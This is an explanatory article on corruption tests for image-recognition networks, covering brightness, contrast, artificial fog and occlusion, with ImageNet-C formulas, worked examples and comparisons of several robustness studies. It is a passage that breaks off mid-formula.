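# Image corruption tests for neural networks: brightness, contrast, fog and black-square occlusion

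## What a corruption test checks

A corruption test checks whether a neural network that recognises images still gives the right answer after a tester alters a picture in a simple, prescribed way. The tester brightens a labelled photograph, reduces its contrast, adds artificial fog or covers part of it with a black square, then runs the network again. A person would still recognise what the picture shows, so the correct answer should not change. The network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, and reading the code reveals very little about them, so testers study how it responds to different inputs.

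The seed image is the original photograph. A corruption changes it using a fixed rule that does not depend on what the image shows, and the severity setting controls how strong the change is.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports an example from a network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving design. The network correctly outputs a left turn for a picture of the road ahead, but for a slightly darker copy it outputs a right turn, which would put the car into the guardrail.

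The two pictures differ only in brightness, so the darkening must have caused the change in output. A mistake on a new photograph is harder to explain, because the camera angle, the background or a wrong label might have caused it. The pair is also a counterexample to any claim that this network steers the same way in any light. It doesn't show how often such failures occur or what inside the network produces them.

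*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed testing ordinary software with new tests derived from old ones. In 2017, DeepXplore and DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues) applied this approach to neural networks, using altered copies of real inputs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) then introduced ImageNet-C, a shared benchmark that applies 15 corruptions at five severities to a standard collection of photographs.

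### The missing answer key

For a classifier, a photograph is an array of numbers. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. The classifier is a function f that takes such an array x and returns a confidence for each of a fixed list of classes. The class with the highest confidence is the label it assigns, f_pred(x). An ordinary classifier assigns a label to every image, even a picture of random speckle.

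*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) uses O(x) for the correct label of an image x. O is the test oracle, which tells the tester what the output should be. Nobody has a program that computes O, or there would be no reason to train the network f. People have already labelled the photographs in a labelled collection, but someone has to look at each new picture to label it. In one experiment, Tian and colleagues made 70,000 altered images from 1,000 seed images. Labelling that many by hand would take far more work than generating them, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem.

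The outputs of ordinary programs can also be hard to check. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a program reports the shortest distance between two points on a large map. Confirming that no shorter route exists is very hard. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare the results. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, and the tester doesn't need to know the true distance to find it. A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind, for how the outputs for two related inputs must be related.

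### Borrowing the seed's label

Dunn and colleagues set out the general scheme for images. It starts from a seed x with a known label O(x). A perturbation function t(x, p) makes the altered image, where p is the setting: how much brightness to add, say, or where to put the square. A constraint d(p) returns true if the setting is mild enough to use and false otherwise. The link between them is an assumption:

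for every image x, if d(p) is true, then O(t(x, p)) = O(x).

A change that satisfies this is label-preserving. A failing test is then an altered image t(x, p) for which

d(p) is true and f_pred(t(x, p)) ≠ O(x).

The tester can compute or look up everything in that second line, so the oracle problem turns into a search for values of p.

The difficult part is now the assumption, which is a claim about what people can recognise and which no program verifies. If d allows fog so thick that it hides the car, the test will record a failure where any human would fail too. Also, d depends only on the setting, while the effect of that setting depends on the picture. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that extra brightness can bring out the objects in a dark image and wash them out in a bright one. A brightness limit that suits every photograph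 would have to be very strict, so in practice testers settle for one that suits most of them.

If the network already mislabels the seed (the unaltered photograph), the definition counts a failure even before any corruption is applied. Dunn and colleagues therefore start from seeds that the network classifies correctly.

### The invariance behind each corruption

A network is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. Each of the four corruptions tests invariance to a different change.

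A brightness test checks whether the network's output stays the same when the amount of light changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich use it to represent changes in daylight intensity. A contrast test checks whether the output stays the same when the difference in brightness between the light and dark parts of the image changes. This difference varies with the lighting and the object's colour. A fog test checks whether the output stays the same when there is haze between the camera and the scene.

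Black squares test whether a network's answer depends on one patch of the image. Pei, Cao and colleagues used a single rectangle to imitate something blocking part of the camera, and many tiny ones to imitate dirt on the lens. A network can be only partly invariant to occlusion because a square erases what it covers, and no network should be expected to name a bird that is completely covered.

### A tiny change of any kind, or a large change of one kind

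Testers usually change an image while keeping its label by using either corruptions or pixel perturbations, which are more common. A pixel perturbation alters every pixel value separately but keeps the whole change very small. In the scheme above, p becomes an array as large as the image, t(x, p) is x + p, and d(p) is true when the size of p is at most ε. Testers measure that size either as the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ distance) or as the straight-line distance between the original and changed images (ℓ2). For pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Dunn and colleagues give typical limits of 16/255 for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ2 on ImageNet, the photograph collection behind ImageNet-C. Changes that small are nearly invisible, so testers trust the original label.

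A pixel perturbation of a 512-by-512 image can change 786,432 values independently, each by a small amount, while a brightness change varies one parameter over a wide range. Neither kind of test covers the other. Adding 1/255 to every value in such an image produces an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5, which is over the usual limit, though no viewer would notice the change. Adding 15/255 produces a distance of about 52 and makes the picture only a little paler. Yet Dunn and colleagues cite pixel perturbations of length 22 that change what an image shows. For large changes, distance is a poor guide to whether the label still applies, so corruption tests rely on the kind of change instead.

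The two also tend to answer different questions. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average,

E over corruptions c of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

that is, the chance that the classifier f gives the correct label y for a corrupted image, averaged over corruptions in roughly the proportions in which they occur in the world. Work on pixel perturbations asks about the worst case: the most damaging change within ε, tailored to the network under test. This is a difference of custom, though, and a tester may just as well hunt for the most damaging brightness setting, as DeepXplore does in effect.

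Hand-specified changes lack variety. Dunn and colleagues describe each one as "a single, narrow change", and the rule applies it in the same way to every image. A network can therefore pass the test at every brightness setting and still fail in light fog.

### What the tester expects of the output

The scheme compares the network's answer with the seed's label. Testers use other standards too, and the choice decides which mistakes they can catch.

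Comparing the network's answer with the label requires a labelled seed image, but it exposes any wrong answer on the altered image, provided the label still applies. Hu and colleagues use the term correctness-preservation for the requirement that accuracy on a set of altered images be at least as high as accuracy on the originals. A network can therefore meet this requirement while failing on some individual images.

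A tester can check whether the network gives the transformed image the same answer as the seed, f_pred(t(x, p)) = f_pred(x). This is a metamorphic relation, and Hu and colleagues call the matching requirement prediction-preservation. The seeds need no labels, but the check measures consistency, not correctness. A network passes if it labels an ambulance "police car" both in clear weather and in fog, and it fails if it gets the clear picture wrong and the foggy one right.

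Strict equality makes little sense where the output is a number. A car can follow the same bend safely at slightly different steering angles, so a very tight relation raises many false alarms and a loose one lets real errors through. Tian and colleagues settled on this condition:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, θ̂ is the human-labelled angle for the seed, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a factor the tester picks. For Chauffeur, one of the networks they tested, the MSE was 0.06 with angles scaled so that 25 degrees equals 1, so λ = 1 would accept any angle within about six degrees of the label. They call the condition a metamorphic relation, but it is closer to a label comparison with some tolerance because it uses a human label.

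The remaining option is to check whether several networks agree, which software engineers call differential testing. Pei, Cao and colleagues took seed images that three networks labelled the same way, altered them, and looked for altered versions on which the networks disagreed. If one network outputs "car" and another "face", at least one of them is wrong. Unlike the other two comparisons, this one still works when the alteration changes the correct label, as long as the picture still has a single correct label.

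Differential testing needs at least two networks for the same task, and it can't detect a mistake that all of them make. Pei and colleagues think shared mistakes are unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Their own three driving networks were not very independent, since all were variants of DAVE-2 and the researchers trained them on the same driving data.

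### Why a pass proves less than a failure

One failing test disproves an invariance, but no number of passes at sampled settings proves it, because invariance covers every setting that d allows. In one set of experiments, Tian and colleagues used ten brightness settings, from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and ten contrast settings, from 1.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. A network might pass at 40 and 50 but fail at 45, since its answer isn't guaranteed to hold between tested settings. It might also fail outside the tested range. All ten brightness settings lighten the picture, so these tests would not have found the darkened road case in DeepXplore.

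The other corruptions leave more cases untested. A black square 50 pixels wide fits into a 512-by-512 image in 214,369 different positions. Fog varies in its random pattern as well as its thickness. ImageNet-C generates a separate fog pattern for each image, so a pass shows only that the network handles that fog on that photograph.

A network can also pass a corruption test by luck. In *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022) describe a network that based its answer "ambulance" on the wheels, the siren and the cross mark. On a brighter copy, the siren and the cross no longer supported the answer, but the network still output "ambulance". They attribute this to a guess among car-like classes. They used software that estimates which pixels contributed to an output, and they acknowledge that such estimates can be inaccurate. Lucky passes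 are possible even if these estimates are wrong, because in a test with two equally common classes, a network that ignores the corrupted picture and guesses will still be right half the time.

Pei, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that their testing tools cannot show that no errors exist, even for one image and one kind of change. But pixel values are whole numbers between 0 and 255, so even a continuous range of brightness settings produces only finitely many different versions of an image, and a program can check them all. The resulting proof covers only that image. Extending it to others relies on the usual machine learning assumption that what a network learns from representative data holds for new data from the same source. Pei, Wang and colleagues say only that the guarantee should "hopefully" generalise.

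## Changing brightness and contrast

A brightness setting is meaningful only with the formula that uses it. Programmers use several formulas for brightness and several others for contrast, and the same photograph can look quite different depending on which one the tester picks.

### Three ways to brighten a picture

The simplest rule adds the same number to every pixel value. Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, write brightness and contrast changes as a single equation,

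Out = In × gain + bias,

in which the bias sets the brightness and the gain sets the contrast. MMCV, a software library for computer vision, brightens a picture by multiplying every value by a factor. The operation that Gao and Han call a contrast change is therefore a brightness change in MMCV. Tensorpack, another library, lists "Brightness" and "BrightnessScale" as separate operations.

Hendrycks and Dietterich brightened images differently for ImageNet-C. Their method converts each pixel from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value (HSV), adds a constant c to the value V, and converts the pixel back. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is the distance from grey, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers, as MathWorks defines it. Hue and saturation stay the same, so the red, green and blue numbers all grow by the same factor, (V + c)/V.

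Here is what each rule does to a bright brown pixel and a dark one, with settings that raise the bright pixel's red from 200 to 251:

| Rule | Pixel (200, 100, 50) | Pixel (20, 10, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 51 to every value | (251, 151, 101) | (71, 61, 56) |
| Multiply every value by 1.255 | (251, 126, 63) | (25, 13, 6) |
| Add 0.2 to the HSV value | (251, 126, 63) | (71, 36, 18) |

Plain addition turns the dark brown almost grey. Multiplication keeps the colour but barely lightens the dark pixel. The HSV rule keeps the colour and lightens the dark pixel a lot, because it multiplies that pixel by 3.55 and the bright one by only 1.255. However, no setting of the HSV rule changes a pure red pixel (255, 0, 0), because that pixel already has the highest possible value. Plain addition would turn it pink.

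### Two ways to change contrast

If a test changes contrast by multiplying every pixel by a gain, x' = ax, it changes brightness too. With a gain of 1.5, pixels of 80 and 120 become 120 and 180, so their difference grows from 40 to 60 and their average rises from 100 to 150. If the network then fails, the tester can't tell which change caused it.

ImageNet-C avoids this by moving every value towards the image mean m:

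x' = c(x − m) + m.

The mean stays at m, and every difference between two pixels shrinks by the factor c. A little algebra shows how the two definitions are related:

ax = [a(x − m) + m] + (a − 1)m.

Multiplying every pixel by a gain a is equivalent to scaling the contrast by a around the picture's mean, m, and then adding (a − 1)m to every pixel. The largest gain that Tian and colleagues used, 3.0, would add 200 to a picture whose mean is 100, pushing much of it past white.

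Other definitions of contrast changes don't have the form ax + b. The library imgaug, which is used to alter training images, includes gamma, sigmoid and logarithmic contrast as well as linear contrast. A gamma change raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fixed power, so it alters dark and light regions by different amounts.

### The ImageNet-C settings

YAMLE, a machine-learning package whose corruption code is an adaptation of the released ImageNet-C code, has these settings for ordinary photographs:

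| Severity | Added to the HSV value | The same on a 0–255 scale | Contrast factor c | What remains of a 0–255 range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.4 | 102 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 51 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 0.2 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 102 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 127.5 | 0.05 | 12.75 |

At every setting, the brightness test lightens the image and the contrast test reduces its contrast, although Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast in real scenes can be high or low. A network that fails only in the dark, or only under harsh light with deep shadows, could therefore do well on both tests.

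The code uses milder settings at each severity level for images of 32 pixels or less on a side. For these images, the brightness constants run from 0.05 to 0.3 and the contrast factors from 0.75 to 0.15. At the highest severity, small images therefore keep three times as much of their contrast as large ones.

### Clipping and rounding

Pixel values can't exceed 255, so the ImageNet-C code clips them, replacing any higher result with 255. For example, adding 100 to pixels of 180 and 200 gives 280 and 300, which both become 255. The difference between them is lost, and subtracting 100 again gives 155 for both. If the darker pixel came from pale lettering and the other from a slightly paler sign behind it, neither a network nor a person could read the lettering any more.

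At severity 5, the ImageNet-C brightness rule sets every pixel whose largest RGB number is 128 or more to the maximum HSV value. These pixels can still differ in hue and saturation.

Gao and Han reject a test image if any of its pixel values falls outside 0 to 255, reasoning that such an image could not exist. This prevents clipping, but it also rules out any additive brightening of a photograph with even one white pixel. The rule therefore limits testing on photographs with bright skies or lamps, which are the ones where extra light might cause trouble.

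Reducing contrast never causes clipping, because with c between 0 and 1 each new value lies between the old value and the mean. Rounding still loses detail, since an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers. In a picture with a mean of 128 and c = 0.05, black (0) becomes 121.6 and white (255) becomes 134.35. These round to 122 and 134, leaving 13 levels out of a possible 256, so about twenty neighbouring values share each level. Pixels of 120 and 130 both become 128, and any texture fainter than that 10-level difference may vanish completely. Hendrycks and Dietterich also save the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which discard some faint detail, so the lowest-contrast pictures may lose a little more.

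### When a brightness change cannot matter

For one kind of network, some of these tests have a known result before anyone runs them. Suppose the network's first step is to subtract each image's own mean m from every value and divide by the image's own standard deviation s, a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean. The rest of the network then receives

z = (x − m)/s.

Now change the picture to x' = ax + b, with a greater than 0. The new mean is am + b. The distance of each value from the mean becomes

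(ax + b) − (am + b) = a(x − m),

so the new standard deviation is as. The rest of the network receives

z' = a(x − m)/(as) = (x − m)/s = z.

The network receives the same numbers as before, so its output can't change, whatever weights training produced. The proof covers every positive a and every image except those of a single flat colour, for which s would be 0. Testing could never cover all these cases. Software usually adds a tiny constant to s to prevent division by zero, so in practice the result is only very nearly exact. A negative a would produce a photographic negative, and z' would be −z.

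The proof holds only if the pixel values are not clipped or rounded. For example, three pixels with values of 100, 180 and 200 normalise to about −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93. Adding 50 gives 150, 230 and 250, which normalise to the same values. Adding 100 gives 200, 255 and 255 after clipping at 255. These normalise to about −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so the network can no longer distinguish the second pixel from the third.

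Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges rounding errors. A contrast reduction with c = 0.05 shrinks the standard deviation to a twentieth of its original value, so dividing by it turns a rounding error of half a level into an error of ten levels on the original scale. The network receives a picture with its contrast restored but with coarse steps in place of smooth shading.

The ImageNet-C rules only partly fit the form ax + b. The contrast code computes a separate mean for each colour channel, so b = (1 − c)m is different for red, green and blue. A network cancels this change if it normalises each channel separately, but not if it uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole picture, because the rule shrinks the differences within each channel and leaves the gaps between the channel averages unchanged. The brightness rule fits the form only in a grey picture, where it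 adds the same constant to every pixel. In a colour picture, each pixel has its own multiplier, so normalisation removes only part of the change.

Normalising each image does not suit every network, because it removes overall brightness and colour, which sometimes carry information about the label. For example, normalising each channel separately would make an evenly yellowed leaf look much like a green one.

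### Why ordinary networks are not protected

Most networks do normalise their inputs, but with constants. The developer computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ once, over the whole training set, and uses the same two numbers for every image. The change x' = ax + b then turns the normalised value z = (x − μ)/σ into

z' = az + [b + (a − 1)μ]/σ.

Normalizing each pixel value x to (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training data, removes neither the gain nor the shift. If σ is 60, adding 100 to every pixel value raises every input by about 1.7 standard deviations. Dividing every value by 255, another common choice, is the same formula with μ = 0 and σ = 255.

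Training may still make the network insensitive to part of the change. Its early layers compute weighted sums over small patches of the picture. If the weights add up to zero, as they do in a filter that responds to edges, adding a constant to every pixel value in the patch doesn't change the sum, but multiplying the values by a constant still scales it. Ordinary training doesn't force the weights to add up to zero, and in a filter that responds to a certain colour they usually don't.

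Batch normalisation does not usually correct for one picture being brighter than another. A batch normalisation layer takes each of the network's internal signals, subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and deviation come from the current batch of images. If every image in the batch had the same brightness change, the first such layer would cancel it, apart from effects at the picture's edges. But a batch usually mixes bright and dark pictures, and their differences remain. After training, the layer normally uses stored averages from the training data, so it treats every picture the same way and cannot adjust to an unusually bright one.

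Hendrycks and Dietterich tested VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, with and without batch normalisation. They give its errors as percentages of those made by AlexNet, an older network. Batch normalisation lowered the figure from 68 to 61 for brightness and from 80 to 74 for contrast. It seems to have improved the network generally rather than given it special protection against brightness or contrast changes. The average over all 15 corruptions fell by about as much, from 88.9 to 81.6, and the largest drop, from 102 to 85, was for pixelation, which has nothing to do with lighting.

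Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation corrects each picture before the network receives it, by spreading out the brightness levels within small regions of the image. A ResNet-50, a more recent classifier than AlexNet, was trained for five further epochs (passes through the training data) on pictures treated this way. Its average error over the 15 corruptions fell modestly, from 76.7% to 74.5% of AlexNet's.

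### Two results that seem to conflict

Two papers from 2026 come to very different conclusions about how much brightness matters.

Sayem (2026), in *COD10K-C*, tested networks that find camouflaged animals and other hidden objects in photographs. The network marks the pixels that belong to the object, and the Dice score measures how well the marked area P overlaps the correct area G:

Dice = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

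Sayem applied eight corruptions at five severities to 2,026 test images. Reducing brightness hardly affected the score of a network called SINet-v2, which was 0.734 on the unaltered images (1 is a perfect match) and averaged 0.731 over the five severities. The average was 0.729 under reduced contrast and 0.730 under fog. Motion blur lowered the score to 0.549.

*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes a small network that sorts photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants into 12 healthy and diseased classes. It classified 99.57% of the unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 90.21% at the mildest of five brightening levels and to 23.85% at the strongest, where guessing would score about 8%. Of the five corruptions tested, brightening did the most damage on average, lowering accuracy by 43.18 percentage points over the five levels. At the strongest level,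 however, accuracy was slightly lower with noise (20.16%) and darkening (23.21%).

Part of the disagreement arises because the tests differ. The brightness test in COD10K-C only darkens the picture, multiplying it by factors from 0.85 down to 0.30. This can't clip any pixel values, and even the strongest setting leaves about 77 levels. COD10K-C therefore has no brightening result that could contradict the one for AgroVisNet. Its contrast test uses the same five factors, so its strongest setting is only as strong as severity 2 in ImageNet-C. Its fog test is also a mild change of the same kind. Sayem blends the picture with a plain white one, and if the blend is the usual weighted average, each pixel value x becomes ax + b, with a = 0.56 and b = 112 at the strongest setting.

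Mandal and colleagues don't give a formula or a range for their brightness changes, so nobody can line up their five levels with anyone else's. Among the brightness and contrast changes, darkening is the only one that both papers tested:

| | Sayem | Mandal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark the pixels of a hidden object | Choose one of 12 plant conditions |
| Score | Dice overlap | Accuracy |
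| Darkening rule | Multiply by 0.85 to 0.30 | Five levels, no formula |
| Average loss from darkening | 0.3 to 3.9 points, depending on the network | 33.7 points |
| Contrast test | Factors from 0.85 to 0.30 | None |

A point is 0.01 of Dice or one percentage point of accuracy. The gap is still very wide, and the use of different metrics can't easily explain all of it.

SINet-v2 is also the most favourable case in COD10K-C. Under reduced brightness, ZoomNet and PFNet each lost around 5%, falling from 0.699 to 0.660 and from 0.681 to 0.649. Sayem writes that the networks keep 97% of their clean score under fog, but the reported scores give about 96% for both ZoomNet and PFNet. The brightness and contrast results are averages over five levels, so they could hide a larger loss at the strongest level.

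Sayem attributes some of the robustness to batch normalisation, but the other results make that hard to accept. SINet-v2, ZoomNet and PFNet all build on ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, yet their losses differ by a factor of ten. AgroVisNet's performance collapsed even though it uses batch normalisation throughout, with stored averages.

Sayem's other explanation, that changing brightness or contrast doesn't move the shapes in the picture, is more convincing. Finding a camouflaged object depends on edges and texture, which are differences between neighbouring pixels. Multiplying the picture by a constant below 1 makes those differences smaller but doesn't move them. Naming a plant disease also depends on colour, and some of the 12 conditions differ in their pattern of yellowing. A network that learned the shade of sick leaves in the training photographs would do worse when that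 shade changed.

The training photographs probably matter even more. Mandal and colleagues photographed their plants under controlled light and then filtered the images to even out brightness between sessions. During training they randomly varied the contrast by up to 10% but didn't vary the brightness. They divided pixel values by 255 and didn't correct images individually, so training did little to teach the network that the same leaf can be lighter or darker. They draw this conclusion themselves but did not test it by retraining the network with varied brightness.

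Training on altered images helped on COD10K-C. Sayem trained one network, RobustCODLite, on all eight corruptions, and its average score on corrupted images was 0.632 with that training and 0.591 without it. The comparison rests on a single training run. Such training also can't fully explain how well networks handle brightness changes, because RobustCODLite lost 1.8 points under darkening while SINet-v2, which Sayem used as its developers released it, lost only 0.3.

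Some of AgroVisNet's failures may be due to detail missing from the images rather than to the network. Mandal and colleagues arranged their lighting to avoid overexposure, which they say "removes lesion texture", and strong artificial brightening can also remove it by clipping. A plant scientist might not be able to name the disease from such a picture either. Clipping is a less obvious explanation for failures on the darkened pictures. Darkening by multiplication would have clipped nothing and kept most of the detail, but subtracting a constant may have turned the darker parts of the leaf black. Without the formula, there's no way to tell which method was used.

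Mandal and colleagues ran the corruption tests only on AgroVisNet, but they also trained six larger networks on the same plant photographs, starting from versions already trained on ImageNet. Testing those six as well would take fairly little extra work and would help explain why AgroVisNet failed on brightened pictures. If the larger networks also failed, the evenly lit photographs would be the likely cause. If they handled the brightened pictures well, the more likely cause would be AgroVisNet's small size or the fact that it was trained only on those photographs.

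## Adding artificial fog

Fog reduces contrast and lightens the dark parts of a picture, so a fog test partly repeats the brightness and contrast tests. Real fog also hides a distant lorry while leaving the nearest car almost clear, an effect those tests don't reproduce. The ImageNet-C fog rule adds a random cloud over the whole picture without accounting for distance. Other fog tests use a formula from optics to hide distant objects more than near ones.

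### A random cloud over the picture

The ImageNet-C code in YAMLE makes its cloud, called a plasma fractal, with the diamond-square algorithm, which can also generate the heights of an imaginary landscape. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels it works like this:

1. The code sets one corner of a 256-by-256 grid to 0. The grid wraps round at its edges, so this single point serves as all four corners.
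2. The point in the middle of the square gets the average of the four corners plus a random number between −10,000 and 10,000.
3. The midpoint of each side gets the average of the four nearest known points plus another random number from the same range. The known points now form a grid with half the spacing.
4. The code repeats steps 2 and 3 on the smaller squares, using smaller random numbers each time. After eight rounds all 65,536 points have a value.
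5. It subtracts the lowest value from every point and divides by the highest value that remains, which gives a pattern P running from 0 to 1.

The large random numbers in the early rounds produce broad banks of fog, and the small ones in the later rounds add wisps. At severities 1 and 2, the range of the random numbers shrinks to a quarter of its previous size with each round. At severity 5, it shrinks only to about half, so the strongest fog is also the most ragged.

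The code then adds the cloud to the picture and rescales the result. With pixel values x between 0 and 1, it computes

x' = (x + c·P) · M/(M + c),

where c is the strength of the fog and M is the highest value anywhere in the picture. All three colour channels get the same P, which makes the fog grey or white. The brightest possible result comes from x = M and P = 1, and it equals M, so this rule never clips.

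Take two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, where the cloud has nearly the same value. The cloud cancels out of their difference:

x₁' − x₂' = (x₁ − x₂) · M/(M + c).

Most photographs contain at least one nearly white pixel, so M is usually close to 1. At severity 5, c is 3 and the factor is 1/4. Pixels that were 80 levels apart end up 20 apart. The fog test is therefore also a contrast test, with a random texture on top:

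| Severity | Fog strength c | Contrast left after fog (M = 1) | Contrast left in the ImageNet-C contrast test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 29% | 20% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 29% | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 25% | 5% |

Only the raggedness of the fog pattern changes between severities 3 and 4. To find out whether a network failed because of the fog's texture or the lost contrast, a tester can run the network again on the same photograph without fog, with its contrast reduced by the same factor as the fog reduced it.

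The code multiplies every pixel by M/(M + c), even where P is 0 and there is no fog. At severity 5, a white wall in a gap between the clouds therefore comes out dark grey, at 64 out of 255, whereas a real gap in the fog would leave it white. The contrast factor is also the same under the thickest part of the cloud as under the thinnest. A given severity reduces contrast more in dim pictures. If the brightest pixel is only 0.5, a strength of 3 leaves a seventh of the contrast instead of a quarter.

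### Fog that thickens with distance

The physical model goes back to Koschmieder's law, which describes how light fades as it crosses hazy air. It gives the foggy pixel I as

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d).

J is the pixel's colour in the clear scene, and d is the distance from the camera to the object it shows. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that still reaches the camera. Every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so t falls exponentially with d, and β determines the fraction. The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera. This air light has the colour A and is weighted by 1 − t, the share of the object's light that was lost.

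Suppose β is 0.02 per metre and A is 200 on the 0–255 scale. A dark car has a pixel value of 40, and the road behind it has a value of 120.

| | Clear | 10 metres away | 100 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission t | 1 | 0.819 | 0.135 |
| Car | 40 | 69 | 178 |
| Road | 120 | 134 | 189 |
| Difference | 80 | 65 | 11 |

At 10 metres the car still stands out well. At 100 metres both values have moved most of the way towards the air light, and the difference between them has shrunk to 13.5% of what it was. The fraction of contrast that remains at any distance is t. In this fog, t falls to a quarter at about 69 metres. The strongest ImageNet-C fog leaves a quarter of the contrast in every object, near or far, as if they were all 69 metres away in this fog. Sayem's fog test blends the whole picture with white, which also has the effect of putting everything at one distance.

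Weather services describe fog by its visibility, the distance at which t drops to 0.05. Mohamed and Huang (2026) calculate in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that this distance is about 3/β, or 150 metres in the example. Fog officially means a visibility below one kilometre, so β has to be at least 0.003 per metre. A severity defined by visibility has a meaning outside the test, unlike "severity 3" in ImageNet-C.

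In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), Sakaridis and colleagues applied the formula to street scenes. They added fog, at several levels of visibility, to photographs from Cityscapes, a collection from Germany and neighbouring countries in which people have labelled what each pixel shows. The foggy copies, called Foggy Cityscapes, kept the labels of the clear originals. For comparison, they also labelled 101 photographs of real foggy roads.

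In 2022, Kar, Yeo and colleagues introduced 3D Common Corruptions, a general-purpose set of corruptions. According to Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, it uses scene depth to make the corruptions look more realistic. Other simulators add random variation to the physical fog model. Mohamed and Huang cite one that varies the attenuation coefficient β with height and, using random noise, from place to place. Thicker patches then both add more air light and hide more of the scene, unlike those in the ImageNet-C cloud.

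### Finding the distances and the fog colour

An ordinary photograph doesn't record the distance d. Mohamed and Huang compared two ways of estimating it. Marigold-DC starts from a laser scanner's scattered distance readings and estimates the distances at the points in between. Depth Pro estimates every distance from the photograph alone. On street scenes with known distances of up to 120 metres, Marigold-DC was more accurate, with a typical error of 1.9 metres compared with 3.9 metres for Depth Pro.

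They chose Depth Pro anyway because it handles the sky better. The laser gets no reading there, and in their example Marigold-DC placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. With β at 0.02, a sky at 45 metres would keep 41% of its contrast and look strangely clear above a fogged street. Depth Pro placed it between about 2,200 and 10,000 metres away, and any distance in that range gives complete fog. At this β, an error of 3.9 metres on a nearby car changes t by only about 8%.

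Fog droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally, so sampling the fog colour A from a clear sky makes the fog too blue. Mohamed and Huang therefore use the same value for red, green and blue, and keep it between 0.64 and 0.86, a range they took from over 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog.

The researchers showed 22 volunteers 20 pairs of foggy pictures, one from their method and one from an earlier collection called Multifog KITTI, with matched visibility. The volunteers picked the new method's picture as more realistic in 93% of 440 judgements. The new fog showed no similar advantage for training object detectors. The researchers pre-trained detectors on each kind of fog and then trained them further on real foggy photographs. The difference in their scores on real fog was within the variation between training runs, and the older fog had the highest average. Both kinds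 used distances from Depth Pro in that comparison, so it mainly tested the fog colour. Still, looking realistic to people is weak evidence that an artificial fog affects a network as real fog would.

### Two fog tests from 2026

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, tested networks that combine the views of six car cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above. RESBev is an add-on that predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own motion, then corrects the prediction with whatever it can use from the damaged images. Their fog follows the scattering model at three densities, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true vehicle areas, divided by the total area the two cover together (intersection over union, or IoU), here in percent:

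| Network, without the add-on | Clear | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 27.1 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 32.0 | 25.3 | 18.7 |

SimpleBEV was the best of the four models in clear weather but fell behind GaussianLSS and BEVFormer in the lightest fog. Scores did not fall in proportion to fog density across the three densities tested. GaussianLSS lost about one point when the density quadrupled from 0.3 to 1.2, then six more when it rose by another 25%.

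With the add-on, LSS scored about 28 and BEVFormer about 39 at all three fog densities. Fog was one of the five corruptions used to train the add-on, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would handle fog it had not been trained on. Scores were very similar under snow and darkness, which were not among the five.

Zhuo and colleagues don't give a unit for the densities. If the unit were per metre, a density of 0.3 would mean a visibility of 10 metres, and 1.5 would mean 2 metres, less than the length of a car. The distances must be on some other scale, and without knowing it, readers can't tell what weather the three levels correspond to.

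The second test has ten fog levels. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, asked how fog affects a detector that looks for small drones from the ground. They used YOLOv5m, a widely used object detector, and a collection of drone videos without distance information. In place of real distances they used a formula from earlier work:

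d = √(longer side of the image) − 0.04ρ,

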